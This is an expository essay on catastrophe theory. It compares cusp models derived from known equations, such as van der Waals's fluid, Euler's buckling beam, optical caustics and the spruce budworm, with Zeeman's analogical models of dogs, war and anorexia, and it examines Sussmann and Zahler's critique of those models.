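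Wars have causes besides the threat and the cost, but leaving them out damages the shape of the model less than one might expect. If five causes act and a modeller varies two while the other three stay fixed, the result is a flat slice through a five-dimensional control space, and a typical slice contains only folds and cusps. The thresholds in the slice still move whenever one of the other three causes changes. Suppose the true tilt of the landscape is a + c, and the modeller doesn't know about c. With b = 3, the upward jump comes at a = 2 when c = 0, but at a = 0.5 when c = 1.5.

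**Genericity.** An "open and dense" set need not include nearly every case, so a real system may not be generic. Assuming genericity is sensible for a strip of card, because no card is perfectly even and the slight unevenness supplies the tilt that the exceptional symmetrical case lacks.

Other systems are exceptional because of a real constraint on how they behave. An isolated population with no measles will stay free of it, however infectious the disease is, so zero cases is always a resting state. A simple model has the potential x³/3 − bx²/2, where x is the number of cases and b measures how easily the infection spreads. As b rises past zero, the state with no cases loses its stability and a state with some cases becomes stable. This exchange doesn't occur in a generic family with one control, because a small tilt in the potential would destroy it. In an isolated population, however,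 such a tilt would mean cases appearing without a source of infection. The theorem holds for typical functions, and deciding whether a particular system is typical requires knowledge of the epidemic or embryo being modeled.

A system with two controls that meets all the theorem's conditions need not have a cusp. Folds and cusps are the only singularities that can typically occur, but neither has to. For example, the potential x³/3 − (a + b)x has two controls and a line of folds but no cusp. If b is held near 3 in the cusp formula, the system has two stable states and two thresholds but never comes near the cusp point.

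Counting the common kinds of behaviour doesn't identify the type of catastrophe either. Zeeman wrote that three kinds of behaviour determine the butterfly just as two kinds determine the cusp. But the function x²(x² − 1)² has three hollows, at −1, 0 and 1, and no controls. The butterfly describes how three hollows can emerge from a single point, and a system with three hollows may never meet conditions that produce such a point.

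### What a change of coordinates erases

The freedom to relabel the axes keeps the list short, but it also removes most of the information a forecaster wants. In the worked example, the state jumps from −1 to 2 at a = 2. If we measure the cause as A = 50 + 10a and the state as X = x/100, the same jump comes at A = 70 with a size of 0.03. Both descriptions are of the same type, and so are infinitely many others with curved scales. If you know only that a system has a cusp, you don't know where its threshold lies or how far the state will jump.

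Casti's paper on dying stars has this problem even though physicists had already worked out much of the answer. They had calculated a curve of a dead star's mass against its central density, with two "crushing points" at which the star becomes unstable. Casti noticed that the curve resembled a slice through a cusp surface, and proposed a surface made of two joined cusps, with mass and pressure as the controls. He then called finding the position of the axes and the exact equations of the thresholds a worthwhile exercise. He added that if the axes lay elsewhere, a white dwarf might become a black hole smoothly. So the theory alone could not determine whether a star in the relevant range would collapse suddenly.

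The theorem is also local. Harré and colleagues explain that if a suitable family with two controls starts from a function that begins with x⁴, you can ignore all the higher powers of x and still get the right shape near the cusp point. But the size of the region where this works isn't fixed. With a = 0, subtracting x⁶/60 from the cusp potential moves the hollows only from ±0.71 to ±0.73 when b = 0.5, but removes them when b = 3, so the state runs away in one direction or the other. Both potentials have exactly the same cusp at the origin, so a modeller who identified it there and drew the rest of the surface from the standard formula would predict a jump between two stable states where the system has neither.

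### The charge that the theorem is uninformative

Héctor Sussmann of Rutgers University and his co-author Raphael Zahler, the best-known critics of the applications, concluded that the theorem was of almost no use to modellers outside physics and engineering. Their standard was testability. In *Catastrophe Theory: A Preliminary Critical Study* (1976), Sussmann calls his view of science "Popperian", after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must risk being proved wrong. He therefore left out nearly all of Thom's own applied work. He studied only applications to political science, sociology and economics, because he was interested in how the social sciences use mathematics.

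By that standard, a bare claim that "this process is a cusp" does badly. Its defenders can move a misplaced threshold with a smooth change of scale, and if the surface has the wrong shape far from the cusp point, they can say the claim was only local. Sussmann and Zahler also argued that one can fit some surface to any set of points, so a local estimate never verifies a global form. Rosser replies that this would rule out confidence tests for every nonlinear statistical model. He is right about models that specify particular units and a particular formula, since new data can contradict them. Sussmann and Zahler's argument is much stronger against a model whose only support is the theorem, because the theorem specifies neither.

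The theorem still makes a testable prediction. With two controls and a generic potential function, a line along which hollows vanish can end inside the control plane only at a cusp, where it meets a second such line. A threshold that ended there without meeting another would refute the model. Testing this requires varying both controls over a wide range and recording where the jumps happen, which is easy with a device made of rubber bands and a cardboard disc but practically impossible with a government.

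The most technical reply concerned the missing potential function. A *Lyapunov function* is a quantity that keeps falling as a system moves, until the system reaches its attractor. It is weaker than a potential function because the system must go downhill, but not necessarily by the steepest route. For example, if dx/dt = −x − y and dy/dt = x − y, the system spirals into the origin. It has no potential function, because that would require the two cross-effects to be equal and they are −1 and 1, but x² + y² falls the whole way. Harré and colleagues report that Thom pointed out that a Lyapunov function exists near any attractor of any dynamical system. The economist Hans-Walter Lorenz also looked to Lyapunov functions as a substitute for a potential function.

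The reply shows that something like a landscape exists around every attractor. But the modeller needs a landscape whose hollows disappear when the system jumps, and Harré and colleagues say that in general a local Lyapunov function won't behave like that. The point that jumps from rest to a cycle shows how it can fail. While a is negative, r² is a Lyapunov function near the origin. When a passes zero, the system begins to climb out of the bowl that r² describes, but the bowl itself doesn't flatten or move.

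Poston (1978), in *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, defended the theory's users partly by attacking the critics' accuracy. One of Zahler and Sussmann's targets was a model of denaturation, the process in which a protein loses its folded shape. According to Poston's notes, they didn't know of two later papers on the same model, which had already dealt with every objection that didn't depend on misrepresentation. If so, the critics were unfair to that model, but this doesn't defend the models of a dog or a war, which had no comparable series of papers.

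A more recent result gives a better idea of what one would have to observe to infer a cusp. In *Bistable boundary conditions implying codimension 2 bifurcations*, Rand and Saez (2023) consider generic families of smooth dynamical systems with two controls, without starting from a potential function, and allow cycles as well as resting states. They show that a certain pattern of two stable states around the edge of a region of the control plane implies a bifurcation of codimension 2 inside it, one that typically needs two controls to occur. The cusp is one example.

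The worked example illustrates the idea on a rectangle in the control plane, with a running from −3 to 3 and b from −1 to 3. The system has one stable state along three sides of the rectangle. Along the fourth side, b = 3, it has two stable states when a is between −2 and 2, with a threshold at each end of that range. The two threshold lines that enter the rectangle at these points can't end inside it or leave through another side, so they must join. The lower stable state disappears at one line, and the upper one disappears at the other. If the lines joined smoothly, the same state would disappear along their whole length, so there must be a cusp somewhere on the joined line.

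Zeeman's argument about the dog was closer to this than his summary of the theorem suggests, because he assumed that behaviour has two modes when rage and fear are both strong and changes smoothly when they are weak. Those assumptions describe a whole region of the control plane, which a single jump, or a few jumps along one path, can't establish.

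## Cases where the threshold follows from known equations

Physicists had mapped the control plane of a fluid, a system with two stable states, about a century before Thom. The state is the fluid's density, and the controls are temperature and pressure, both of which an experimenter can set. The cusp follows from the equation relating density to temperature and pressure, so it can be derived without Thom's theorem.

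### Van der Waals's equation

In an ideal gas, pressure multiplied by volume is proportional to temperature. In his 1873 doctoral thesis, Johannes Diderik van der Waals corrected this law in two ways. Molecules take up room, so the space they can move in is smaller than the container. They also attract one another, which lowers the pressure by an amount proportional to the square of the density. Each correction adds a constant whose value depends on the fluid.

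Every such fluid has a critical point, a temperature and pressure at which the difference between liquid and gas disappears. If we measure the pressure p, the temperature t and the density d as multiples of their values at that point, both constants drop out:

(p + 3d²)(3 − d) = 8td

The term 3d² represents the attraction between molecules, and 3 − d represents the space left for them to move in, which falls to zero when the density reaches three times its critical value.

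To find the cusp, write each quantity as a deviation from the critical point: d = 1 + x, p = 1 + P and t = 1 + T. The left-hand side multiplies out to 8 + 2P + 8x − Px − 3x³, and the right-hand side to 8 + 8T + 8x + 8Tx. The terms in x² have cancelled. Collecting the rest and dividing by 3 gives

x³ + (8T + P)x/3 + (8T − 2P)/3 = 0

This is the cusp equation x³ − bx − a = 0, with a = (2P − 8T)/3 and b = −(8T + P)/3. Hongler, Gallay and Hashemi (2024) get the same cubic in slightly different units in *Nonlinear Economic State Equilibria via van der Waals Modeling*. They then use it as an analogy for prices and demand, but the algebra doesn't depend on the analogy.

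Cooling the fluid raises both a and b, while squeezing it raises a and lowers b, so neither temperature nor pressure is a normal or a splitting factor by itself. Zeeman calls controls of this kind conflicting factors.

The derivation involves no approximation. Moro (2013), in *Shock dynamics of phase diagrams*, finds the cusp by expanding the van der Waals equation around the critical point, the kind of local result Thom's theorem would suggest. But because the equation is a cubic in the density, it matches the cusp at any distance from that point. The match covers only the equilibrium densities. The fluid's actual potential contains a logarithm, and although it has stationary points at the same densities as the cusp's quartic potential, its minima have different depths.

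At nine tenths of the critical temperature (T = −0.1), the cubic has three solutions when the pressure is between 0.42 and 0.72 of its critical value. Under the delay rule, a gas under slowly rising pressure would condense at 0.72, and a liquid under slowly falling pressure would boil at 0.42. In fact van der Waals's fluid should do both at 0.65, where Maxwell's rule puts the switch, with the density jumping between 0.43 and 1.66 times its critical value. (A modeller who trusted the depths of the quartic would put the switch at 0.60.)

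A fluid avoids the delay because it doesn't have to cross the ridge all at once. A small bubble forms, often at a scratch or a speck of dust, and then grows. Moro remarks that the states between Maxwell's line and the edge of the cusp usually go unobserved. But Zeeman points out that physicists have used them to detect subatomic particles, in bubble chambers filled with superheated liquid and cloud chambers filled with supercooled vapour.

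The detour around the cusp point matches the behavior of real fluids much better. A liquid becomes a gas without boiling if it is compressed above its critical pressure, heated past its critical temperature, and then brought back to a lower pressure and cooled.

### The wrong exponent at the critical point

As a fluid warms towards its critical temperature, its liquid becomes less dense and its vapour denser until the two are identical. The cusp predicts how fast the gap between their densities closes. Near the critical point, liquid and gas can coexist where a is approximately zero, so P is about 4T and b is about −4T. The two densities are then x = ±√b, and the gap is 4√(−T).

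E. A. Guggenheim had already compared this kind of law with measurements in *The Principle of Corresponding States* (1945). He found that the densities of eight simple fluids, including argon, oxygen and methane, fell close to a single curve on which the gap is 3.5 times the cube root of −T. The table compares the two formulas and gives each gap as a multiple of the critical density.

| Distance below the critical temperature | Gap from the cusp | Gap from Guggenheim's formula |
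|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.26 | 1.62 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 0.1% | 0.13 | 0.35 |

Later measurements much closer to the critical point gave an exponent of about 0.33, which differs slightly from the 1/3 of a cube-root law and is far from the 1/2 of a square-root law.

Moro's expansion requires only that the equation of state be smooth at the critical point and that the point be generic. Every smooth equation of state with an ordinary critical point therefore gives the square root, whatever its constants, so the error doesn't arise because van der Waals's equation describes real fluids only roughly. A smooth change of coordinates can't turn a square root into a cube root either. The exponent is thus one of the few numbers that Thom's theorem fixes in advance, and the value it gives is wrong for fluids.

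Van der Waals's equation is inaccurate near the critical point because it ignores fluctuations in density. It treats each molecule as subject to the average attraction of all the others, so a single density describes the whole fluid. In a real fluid, the density varies from place to place. Far from the critical point, the denser and thinner patches are a few molecules across and average out. Near the critical point they get wider, and when they are about as wide as a wavelength of light, the clear fluid turns milky.

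A rough estimate from the smooth theory itself shows why these patches matter. Let s be the distance below the critical temperature. In the theory, the fluid's compressibility grows as 1/s and the width of a patch as 1/√s, so the volume of a patch grows as 1/s^(3/2). The mean square fluctuation of the density, averaged over one patch, is proportional to the compressibility divided by that volume, and so to √s. The square of the density gap between liquid and gas is proportional to s. If s falls by a factor of 100, the squared gap also falls by a factor of 100, but the mean square fluctuation falls only by a factor of 10. Close enough to the critical point, the fluctuations are therefore larger than the gap and can't be averaged away.

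In four dimensions, the same estimate gives a squared fluctuation proportional to s, so the fluctuation shrinks only as fast as the gap. In five or more dimensions, the square-root law would still hold. In three, a physicist has to add up the effects of patches of every size, which Kenneth Wilson showed how to do in the early 1970s. The resulting potential is not smooth at the critical point, so it fails the first condition of Thom's theorem.

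*Empirical relationship as a stepping-stone to theory* (2008), a paper on equations of state, accordingly recommends catastrophe theory for phase transitions outside the critical region, and credits Thom with the theoretical grounds for this. This boundary is awkward because the theorem guarantees the shape of the surface only near the cusp point, and in a fluid the predicted shape is wrong there. Further away, the cusp works because van der Waals's equation happens to be a cubic, which was known in 1873, long before catastrophe theory.

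### The buckling beam

Random fluctuations hardly affect a steel beam, because it moves as one object and is far too heavy for the jostling of its atoms to push it over an energy barrier. Zeeman traces the cusp for a beam to Leonhard Euler's 18th-century work.

Take a slender beam of length L, hinged at both ends, with a compressive force C along it and a small sideways force F at the middle. The state variable x is the sideways displacement of the middle. Bending the beam stores elastic energy, but it also lets the ends move closer together, which releases energy because the compression is pushing them that way. If the beam bends into half a sine wave and x is small compared with L, adding up these energies gives

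V = (π²/4L)(E − C)x² + (π⁴E/64L³)x⁴ − Fx

Here E is Euler's buckling load, equal to π² times the beam's bending stiffness divided by L². Near C = E, this is the standard cusp potential, apart from the scales of the axes. As with the strip of card, the sideways force is the normal factor and the compression in excess of E is the splitting factor.

The formula has no adjustable constants. An engineer can find the stiffness by hanging a small weight on the uncompressed beam, and then calculate how it will buckle. With no sideways force and a compression 1% above E, the middle should bow out to one side or the other by 9% of the beam's length. The sideways force needed to snap it across should be 0.17% of E. At 2% above E, that force should be 2.8 times as big, or 0.48% of E, because it grows as the 3/2 power of the excess compression. These figures hold only for small excesses, but with them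 the engineer can calculate the threshold in newtons before the beam has ever buckled.

The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter used the same relation between the two controls in his 1945 thesis. In some structures, the quartic term is negative, which gives the landscape of Zeeman's dual cusp. Such a structure collapses as soon as it buckles, and a small flaw in its shape acts as a normal factor. Koiter showed that the flaw lowers the collapse load in proportion to the 2/3 power of its size. Making the flaw a thousand times smaller therefore makes the loss of strength only a hundred times smaller, which helps explain why thin shells often fail far below the load calculated for a perfect shell. Koiter did this more than twenty years before Thom's first papers on catastrophes, so engineers could reasonably ask what the new theory had added.

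### Caustics and Berry's experiments

In optics, the function behind a caustic, such as the bright curve on a cup of coffee, is the travel time of the light. For a given point on the coffee's surface, this is the time light would take to go from the sun to a spot on the inside of the cup and then to the point. A ray reaches the point from a given spot if the travel time is stationary there, meaning that a small shift in the spot would barely change it. The position of the spot is the state variable, and the coordinates of the point are the controls.

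At a caustic, two rays merge and vanish, as a hollow and a ridge do in the cusp model. When parallel sunlight reflects inside a round cup, the caustic is a bright curve whose tip lies halfway between the centre and the wall. Close to the tip, three reflected rays reach each point on one side of the curve and one reaches each point on the other.

Zeeman notes that with caustics nothing moves toward a minimum, since maxima and minima of the travel time count equally. There is therefore no need to choose between the delay rule and Maxwell's rule. The number of controls is also fixed at three, because a point in space has three coordinates. Thom showed that a stationary caustic can have only three kinds of singular point: the swallowtail, the elliptic umbilic and the hyperbolic umbilic. These points lie on surfaces made of folds, with edges made of cusps.

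Ray optics predicts infinite brightness at a caustic, which is impossible. Light is a wave, so interference spreads the bright line into fringes. George Airy had calculated the fringes for the fold in 1838, to explain the rainbow, and Trevor Pearcey had done so for the cusp in 1946. Michael Berry saw that physicists could find the further cases they needed in Thom's list and put the polynomial for each one straight into the wave calculation.

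His predictions were quantitative. The peak brightness of a caustic increases as the wavelength gets shorter, at a rate that depends on the type of catastrophe. Halving the wavelength should increase the peak by 26% at a fold, 41% at a cusp and 59% at an elliptic umbilic. The theory also gives the spacing of the fringes and the three-dimensional pattern of light and dark. Berry, John Nye and Francis Wright tested the predicted pattern in *The Elliptic Umbilic Diffraction Catastrophe* (1979). They shone a laser through a water drop with a triangular outline, photographed the light at different distances beyond it, and found the three-cornered pattern of spots they had computed.

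Berry's other well-known test, reported with Malcolm Mackley in *The Six Roll Mill* (1977), used the flow of a liquid between six rotating cylinders. In a perfectly symmetrical mill, the liquid is still at a single point in the centre, and the streamlines around it follow the contours of x³ − 3xy². This is the elliptic umbilic with all its controls at zero, so the slightest mismatch between the cylinders should split the still point into two or four, in particular arrangements given by Thom's classification. Berry and Mackley produced the predicted flows by changing the cylinders' speeds. The theorem applies because the liquid is nearly incompressible, which makes the streamlines the contours of a smooth function, although no quantity is being minimised here either.

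When the attacks on the theory began, Berry defended it in a letter to *Nature*, *In support of catastrophe theory* (1977). He was in a strong position to do so because he had used the theorem to find patterns that nobody had calculated, in a system with undisputed equations.

### The spruce budworm

Biology has few laws as reliable as those of optics, but a biologist can still build a model from processes that have been studied separately. The best-known attempt is the spruce budworm model in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems* (1978), by Donald Ludwig, Dixon Jones and C. S. Holling. The budworm is a moth whose larvae eat the needles of fir and spruce in eastern Canada. It stays rare for decades, then multiplies until it strips whole forests.

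Ludwig and his colleagues described the number of larvae per acre, B, by

dB/dt = gB(1 − B/K) − mB²/(h² + B²)

The first term is growth. With plenty of food the population grows at the rate g, and growth stops when B reaches K, the most that the foliage can feed. The second term is predation, mainly by birds. When larvae are scarce, the birds look for other food and eat few of them. As larvae become common, the birds switch to them, but the number of birds and the amount each can eat are limited, so total predation levels off at m. Predation reaches half its maximum when B = h. K increases in proportion to the branches in the forest, and so does h, since birds search branch by branch.

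Because this equation has only one state variable, it always has a potential function. In a middle-aged forest, the potential has two minima, one at a low budworm population, where birds eat larvae as fast as they appear, and one at a high population, where the birds can eat no more and only the supply of needles limits the budworm.

The threshold comes from the risk to a single larva, which is the predation term divided by B, or mB/(h² + B²). This risk is greatest when B = h, where it equals m/(2h). While this maximum exceeds the growth rate g, the birds can hold the population down. As the trees grow, h increases and the maximum falls. Once it drops below g (with a small correction for food), the lower hollow disappears and an outbreak begins.

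The constants came mostly from long field studies in New Brunswick and from a much more detailed simulation of the forest that Jones had built. Ludwig and his colleagues set g at 1.52 a year, so an unchecked population would multiply by 4.6 every year. They set the food limit at 355 larvae per branch, the half-way point of predation at 1.11 larvae per branch, and m at 43,200 larvae per acre per year. A mature forest had about 25,440 branches per acre. The predation figures are the least certain, because a single curve represents the habits of all the birds in a forest.

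With these numbers, the threshold is at about half the branches of a mature forest. At three tenths of the mature number, the stable populations are about 0.4 and 350 larvae per branch, and the unstable equilibrium between them is at 3.4. The hysteresis is so large that, with just these two terms, the upper state persists until the forest is down to just over 1% of its mature branches, so an outbreak should end only after the trees have largely died. The model has a cusp point where the food limit is about five times h, but the real ratio is about 320. A budworm population in New Brunswick would never come near the cusp, and the two folds alone account for its jumps between the lower and upper states.

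Foresters can therefore check the model's claims, and later field work went against the main one. In *Population Dynamics of the Spruce Budworm* (1984), the Canadian ecologist Tomo Royama reexamined the New Brunswick records and concluded that the population rises and falls in a fairly smooth cycle of about 35 years, rather than staying low until something releases it. He attributed the cycle chiefly to changes in the survival of older larvae, caused by parasites, disease and other factors he could not fully identify. Birds and the age of the forest played a small part, and he rejected the theory of two equilibria.

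Ecologists have kept arguing about the budworm since then. Jacques Régnière and colleagues, in *Mate-finding Allee Effect in Spruce Budworm Population Dynamics* (2013), found that many females fail to mate at very low densities. This could create a lower threshold below which a population shrinks, but that threshold would be different from the one in the budworm model and have a different cause. On the evidence so far, the model is well constructed but probably wrong about why outbreaks start.

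Carl Walters (1986) used a fold model of predators and prey to study how to maximize the trout yield from the Great Lakes without causing a collapse. Rosser says this refutes the common charge that catastrophe theory had no practical applications.

### What the mechanism contributes

In each of these cases, the mechanism determined the variables before anyone drew a surface, so nobody had to decide what should count as a beam's splitting factor. The modeller also knew the units and, as with the catastrophe machine, could find out that a predicted threshold was in the wrong place. The fluid and budworm models show that a derivation doesn't guarantee a correct model. But physicists could trace the wrong exponent to the neglect of fluctuations, and Royama could check the survival of larvae against the model's account of predation, because each part of the equations referred to something they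 could study separately.

Catastrophe theory was largely unnecessary for the fluid and the beam, whose thresholds van der Waals and Euler had found with ordinary algebra and calculus. It was more useful in Berry's work on the umbilics, but even there physicists already trusted the equations and used the theorem to organise them, identifying which cases to work out and which features would survive small disturbances. Tim Poston's encyclopedia entry on the theory makes a similar distinction. He writes that physicists, engineers and increasingly biologists have succeeded by applying the methods behind the classification to nonlinear models with precise data, while social scientists have often tried to use the classification theorem itself.

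Zahler and Sussmann were among catastrophe theory's fiercest critics. According to Rosser, even they agreed that it could be applied in physics and engineering, for example in structural mechanics, where a modeller can derive a specific, quantifiable model from physical laws.

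## Models of dogs, wars and anorexia built by analogy

Physicists derived the cusp for the fluid and the beam from known forces. Zeeman instead started from a behaviour with two extremes and fitted the cusp to it. Thom had argued for something similar in a passage on *Continuous models*, where he described the essence of his method as assuming that a differential model underlies a process and drawing conclusions from its existence without knowing what the model is.

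One surface could then model many subjects. In his Strasbourg lecture *Application de la théorie des catastrophes à l'étude des comportements humains*, Zeeman offered a single cusp for any two parties where one is more aggressive than the other, such as capitalism and communism, a man and a woman, or two male baboons competing to lead a troop. The table shows three of his more developed models.

| | Dog | Nation | Patient with anorexia |
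|---|---|---|---|
| State variable | Behaviour, from retreat to attack | Policy, from surrender to full-scale attack | Behaviour, from gorging to fasting |
| Controls | Rage and fear | Threat and cost | Hunger, abnormal attitudes to food, loss of self-control, reassurance |
| What holds the state in place | Networks in the brain | A government seeking public support | Networks in the brain |

### The dog torn between rage and fear

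Zeeman took the dog model's two controls, rage and fear, from the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, who proposed that a dog shows rage by how far it opens its mouth or bares its teeth, and fear by how far it flattens its ears. A dog that feels only rage will probably attack, and one that feels only fear will probably flee. A dog that feels neither does something neutral. When both emotions are strong, the dog may attack or flee, but according to Zeeman it is very unlikely to stay indifferent. A model in which rage and fear cancelled out would wrongly predict indifference in this last case.

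The model reproduces these four observations because Zeeman built them into it. The surface has two sheets where rage and fear are both strong because he assumed two common behaviours there. Saunders (1980), in *An Introduction to Catastrophe Theory*, notes that the model reproduces the features Zeeman started with but says it also reveals sudden jumps and hysteresis. An enraged dog that grows steadily more afraid should keep attacking until it abruptly runs away. A frightened dog that grows steadily angrier should cower until it abruptly attacks, and the two switches should occur at different mixtures of rage and fear.

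Hysteresis would be a real prediction, but it doesn't follow from the four observations. Zeeman says that the dog adopts its most likely behaviour. Taken literally, that is Maxwell's rule, which gives no hysteresis. To get hysteresis, he has to make a further assumption about dogs, the delay rule, under which the dog keeps attacking even when flight has become much more likely than attack.

Another problem is that the measurements of rage and behaviour overlap. The model uses bared teeth to measure rage, but its behaviour axis includes growling and snarling, and a snarling dog bares its teeth. An observer would partly be recording the same thing as both cause and effect.

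### A dog that chooses at random

In a rival model, a dog repeatedly chooses at random among attack, flight and neutral behaviour, with odds of R² to F² to 1, where R is its rage and F its fear. When calm, it is always neutral. With R = 3 and no fear it attacks 90% of the time, and with F = 3 and no rage it flees 90% of the time. With both at 3 it attacks 47% of the time, flees 47% of the time and is neutral only 5% of the time. This model matches all four observations without a potential function or any memory of the dog's earlier behaviour.

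The random dog also jumps from attack to flight as its fear rises, with nothing in between. Two such dogs in nearly the same mood will often do opposite things, which an observer could mistake for divergence. Of the five marks of a cusp, only hysteresis clearly separates the two models. Suppose an experimenter holds rage at 3, slowly raises fear (F) from 0 to 6, and then lowers it again. At F = 3, the random dog attacks 47% of the time whether fear is rising or falling. A cusp dog with thresholds at F = 2 and F = 4 always attacks at F = 3 when fear is rising and always flees when it is falling.

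The experimenter would have to change the dog's fear slowly, because a dog that chose at random and then stuck to its choice for half a minute would also show a hysteresis loop if its fear changed quickly. Hysteresis would be evidence for two stable states, but not specifically for a cusp. A dog that starts to flee when its fear exceeds its rage by 1, and starts to attack when its rage exceeds its fear by 1, would show hysteresis at every level of emotion. In the cusp model, the two thresholds get closer as both emotions weaken, and meet at the cusp point. To test for a cusp, the experimenter would have to measure the gap between the thresholds at several levels of emotion.

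Zeeman's article reports no such experiment on dogs, but biologists later ran a similar one on fish. He had applied the same surface to fish that defend nests on coral reefs, with the size of an intruder and the distance from the nest as controls. In his model, a fish fleeing towards its nest should turn and fight at a "defence" perimeter, while a fish chasing an intruder away should give up at an "attack" perimeter further out. In *Spatial aspects of nest defence by pumpkinseed sunfish* (1981), Colgan and colleagues moved dummy intruders towards and away from nesting males. Over three field seasons, the males defended one boundary when a dummy approached and another when it withdrew, which the researchers took as support for Zeeman's model.

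This is probably the best evidence for any of Zeeman's behavioural models. It counts against the idea that a fish chooses at random, with odds set only by the intruder's size and distance, but not against the idea that it has two fixed thresholds. Colgan and colleagues also found that the attack perimeter varied over the breeding cycle while the defence perimeter did not. The model's two controls don't account for that. A third might, but someone would have to identify and measure it.

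### The nation weighing threat against cost

Isnard and Zeeman presented the war model in a 1975 book on models in the social sciences. They called their examples "modest" and said they aimed to characterise qualitatively the points where a small change in one variable may cause a large change in another.

In the war model, a nation that faces a serious threat at low cost pursues a strong policy, and one that faces a slight threat at high cost pursues a weak one. Policy is neutral when both are low, but when both are high the public splits into "hawks", who want to attack, and "doves", who want to give in. The government keeps adjusting its policy to win more support, but it only compares policies close to its present one. In the Strasbourg lecture, Zeeman gave several reasons why it wouldn't jump to a distant policy that had become more popular. It has to decide quickly and doesn't know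 how support varies among distant policies, a reversal is expensive and loses face, and public opinion changes too often for the government to follow every shift. This is a much better argument for the delay rule than the dog model has.

The model predicts that a threatened nation will make one concession after another and then suddenly declare war, while a nation at war will escalate as its costs rise and then suddenly surrender. In the model, negotiation and compromise lie in the inaccessible middle, and two equally strong nations with similar public opinion may end up with opposite policies.

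The model's main input is a divided public, but a divided public produces two stable policies only if voters are also intolerant of compromise. The lecture uses one curve for both public opinion and the support each policy would receive, though the two can differ greatly. Suppose half the public prefers a policy of 1 and half prefers −1, and each person's support for other policies falls off with distance along a bell curve. If the curve has a standard deviation of 0.5, a compromise at 0 gets 14% of the greatest possible support, while either extreme gets 50%, so the government has two stable policies. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the compromise gets 80% and the extremes get 71%, so the government settles in the middle even though the public is just as divided.

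The lecture also predicts that a government that follows the hawks will fight harder as the public increasingly wants peace, then abruptly give up. The mildest hawks become doves first, so those who remain are more extreme. The cusp gives a different ending. In the worked example, the upper state sinks as a falls towards the threshold. A simultaneous rise in b can push the state up for a while, but close to a fold the hollow always moves towards the ridge. The government's policy should therefore soften just before it collapses, so a war that escalated right up to the surrender would fit the lecture's explanation but contradict its cusp surface.

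### What Sussmann and Zahler objected to

Sussmann and Zahler (1978), in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, used the war model to illustrate the faults of many such models. They argued that the catastrophes only restate that discontinuities exist, that the hypotheses are ambiguous or far-fetched, and that better and simpler mathematical tools are available.

The criticism that the model only restates its assumptions is right about the jumps. If a modeller assumes two policies with nothing stable between them, any change from one to the other has to be sudden. The criticism is less fair when applied to the hysteresis, which follows from the claim that governments compare only neighbouring policies. That claim could be wrong, and a historian could test it by looking for governments that switched to a distant policy as soon as it became more popular.

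The lecture's historical cases show how ambiguous the hypotheses are. For Britain in 1939, "cost" means military spending. Zeeman says this was not increasing while the threat grew, but it had nearly tripled between 1935 and 1938. For Egypt in 1973, he counts buying arms as a reduction in cost, because it lowers spending in the long term. With this much freedom, one can draw almost any war as a path across a fold, and Zeeman drew his paths after the events, with no scale on either axis. He also traced a path for the Soviet Union in the Cuban missile crisis, but explaining Soviet policy in 1962 by a government's search for public support seems far-fetched.

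Negotiation should be the clearest test of the war model, since the cusp makes it inaccessible when threat and cost are both high. In Korea, the two sides negotiated from 1951 to 1953 while the fighting continued. But Zeeman's article also includes a version of the model with a third sheet for compromise, which a defender could apply to Korea. Unless the modeller says in advance which version applies to which war, neither negotiation nor its absence can count against the theory.

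In a simpler model, a government goes to war when more than 60% of the public favours it and stops when fewer than 40% do. This rule gives sudden jumps, delays and hysteresis, and an opinion poll could show that it was wrong. It lacks the cusp's smooth route between the two policies through low threat and low cost, so anyone who prefers the cusp needs evidence that nations sometimes take that route.

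Zeeman had conceded much of this. He told his Strasbourg audience that all his examples were naive and very simplified, and that he meant them to give an idea of a new language. Nobody yet knew, he said, whether the theory allowed a sufficiently scientific analysis of things like stress and guilt. In his article, he admitted that his models described behaviour but did not yet explain it. He then asked what holds an animal's state on the surface, and why it doesn't pass gradually from one sheet to the other.

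He looked for the answer in the limbic system, a part of the brain involved in emotion. He reasoned that if a mood such as self-pity persists, the brain mechanism behind it must be an attractor, which returns the mood to the surface after a disturbance. But he inferred the attractor from the mood's persistence, so it can't explain that persistence unless someone finds independent evidence of the attractor by studying the brain.

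Starting with a rough model can reasonably be defended. *Building dynamic system models*, a textbook chapter from the Santa Fe Institute, points out that psychologists have few first principles and often little data, so they have to begin with simple models, which are difficult to test. A cusp can be a useful guess about what to look for, as it was with the sunfish, but it is less useful as a source of advice. Zeeman concluded from a cusp model of quarrels that you should state your case and leave so that your opponent can calm down, which is sensible but was already common knowledge.

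### Anorexia as a butterfly catastrophe

Zeeman developed the anorexia model with J. Hevesi, a British psychotherapist who treated patients by putting them into trances. In the first phase of the illness, as they described it, the patient fasts obsessively. After about two years, a second phase usually begins, in which she alternates between fasting and gorging. Zeeman read this as a hysteresis cycle between two stable states, with normal eating in the inaccessible middle. A cure would have to make the middle accessible, and for that he turned to the *butterfly catastrophe*, the elementary catastrophe with one state variable and four controls. Its potential function, which can have up to three hollows, is

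V = x⁶/6 − ax − bx²/2 − cx³/3 − dx⁴/4

Hunger is the normal factor, a, and the abnormality of the patient's attitudes to food is the splitting factor, b. The *bias factor*, c, swings the cusp to one side. Here it is loss of self-control, which Zeeman proposed to measure by weight loss. As the patient loses weight, the threshold shifts until her ordinary cycle of hunger crosses it and she begins to gorge. The *butterfly factor*, d, is reassurance. According to Zeeman, it creates a third stable state, a trance, between the other two. After about two weeks and seven trances, her abnormal attitudes usually collapse and she can eat without fear of gorging.

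Fasting and gorging were inputs to this model, taken from observation. Zeeman wrote that catastrophe theory "suggests a theoretical cure", but his collaborator already practised that cure, so the third state was largely an input too. A clinician could check the model's predictions that gorging begins when weight loss passes a threshold and that a patient starts gorging at one level of hunger and stops at another. The article gives no measurements for either prediction.

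The formula doesn't clearly support the role Zeeman gives to reassurance. In the simplest case, with a and c at zero and normal eating at x = 0, the second derivative of V at that point is −b, whatever the value of d. Normal eating is therefore unstable when b is positive, however much reassurance is given, and stable when b is negative, even with none. With b = −4 and d = 0, the only stable state is at 0. Raising the butterfly factor d to 5 keeps that state stable and adds two extreme ones at −2 and 2.

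This doesn't refute the model, because other values of c can change the result and Thom's theorem allows a modeller to mix the controls. Real reassurance might lower b as well as raise d. But then a therapist can't use the butterfly to predict the effect of reassurance, which depends on a mixture that nobody has measured. Zeeman also mentions a fifth control, drowsiness, which he left out. Including it would take the model beyond the seven catastrophes on Thom's list.

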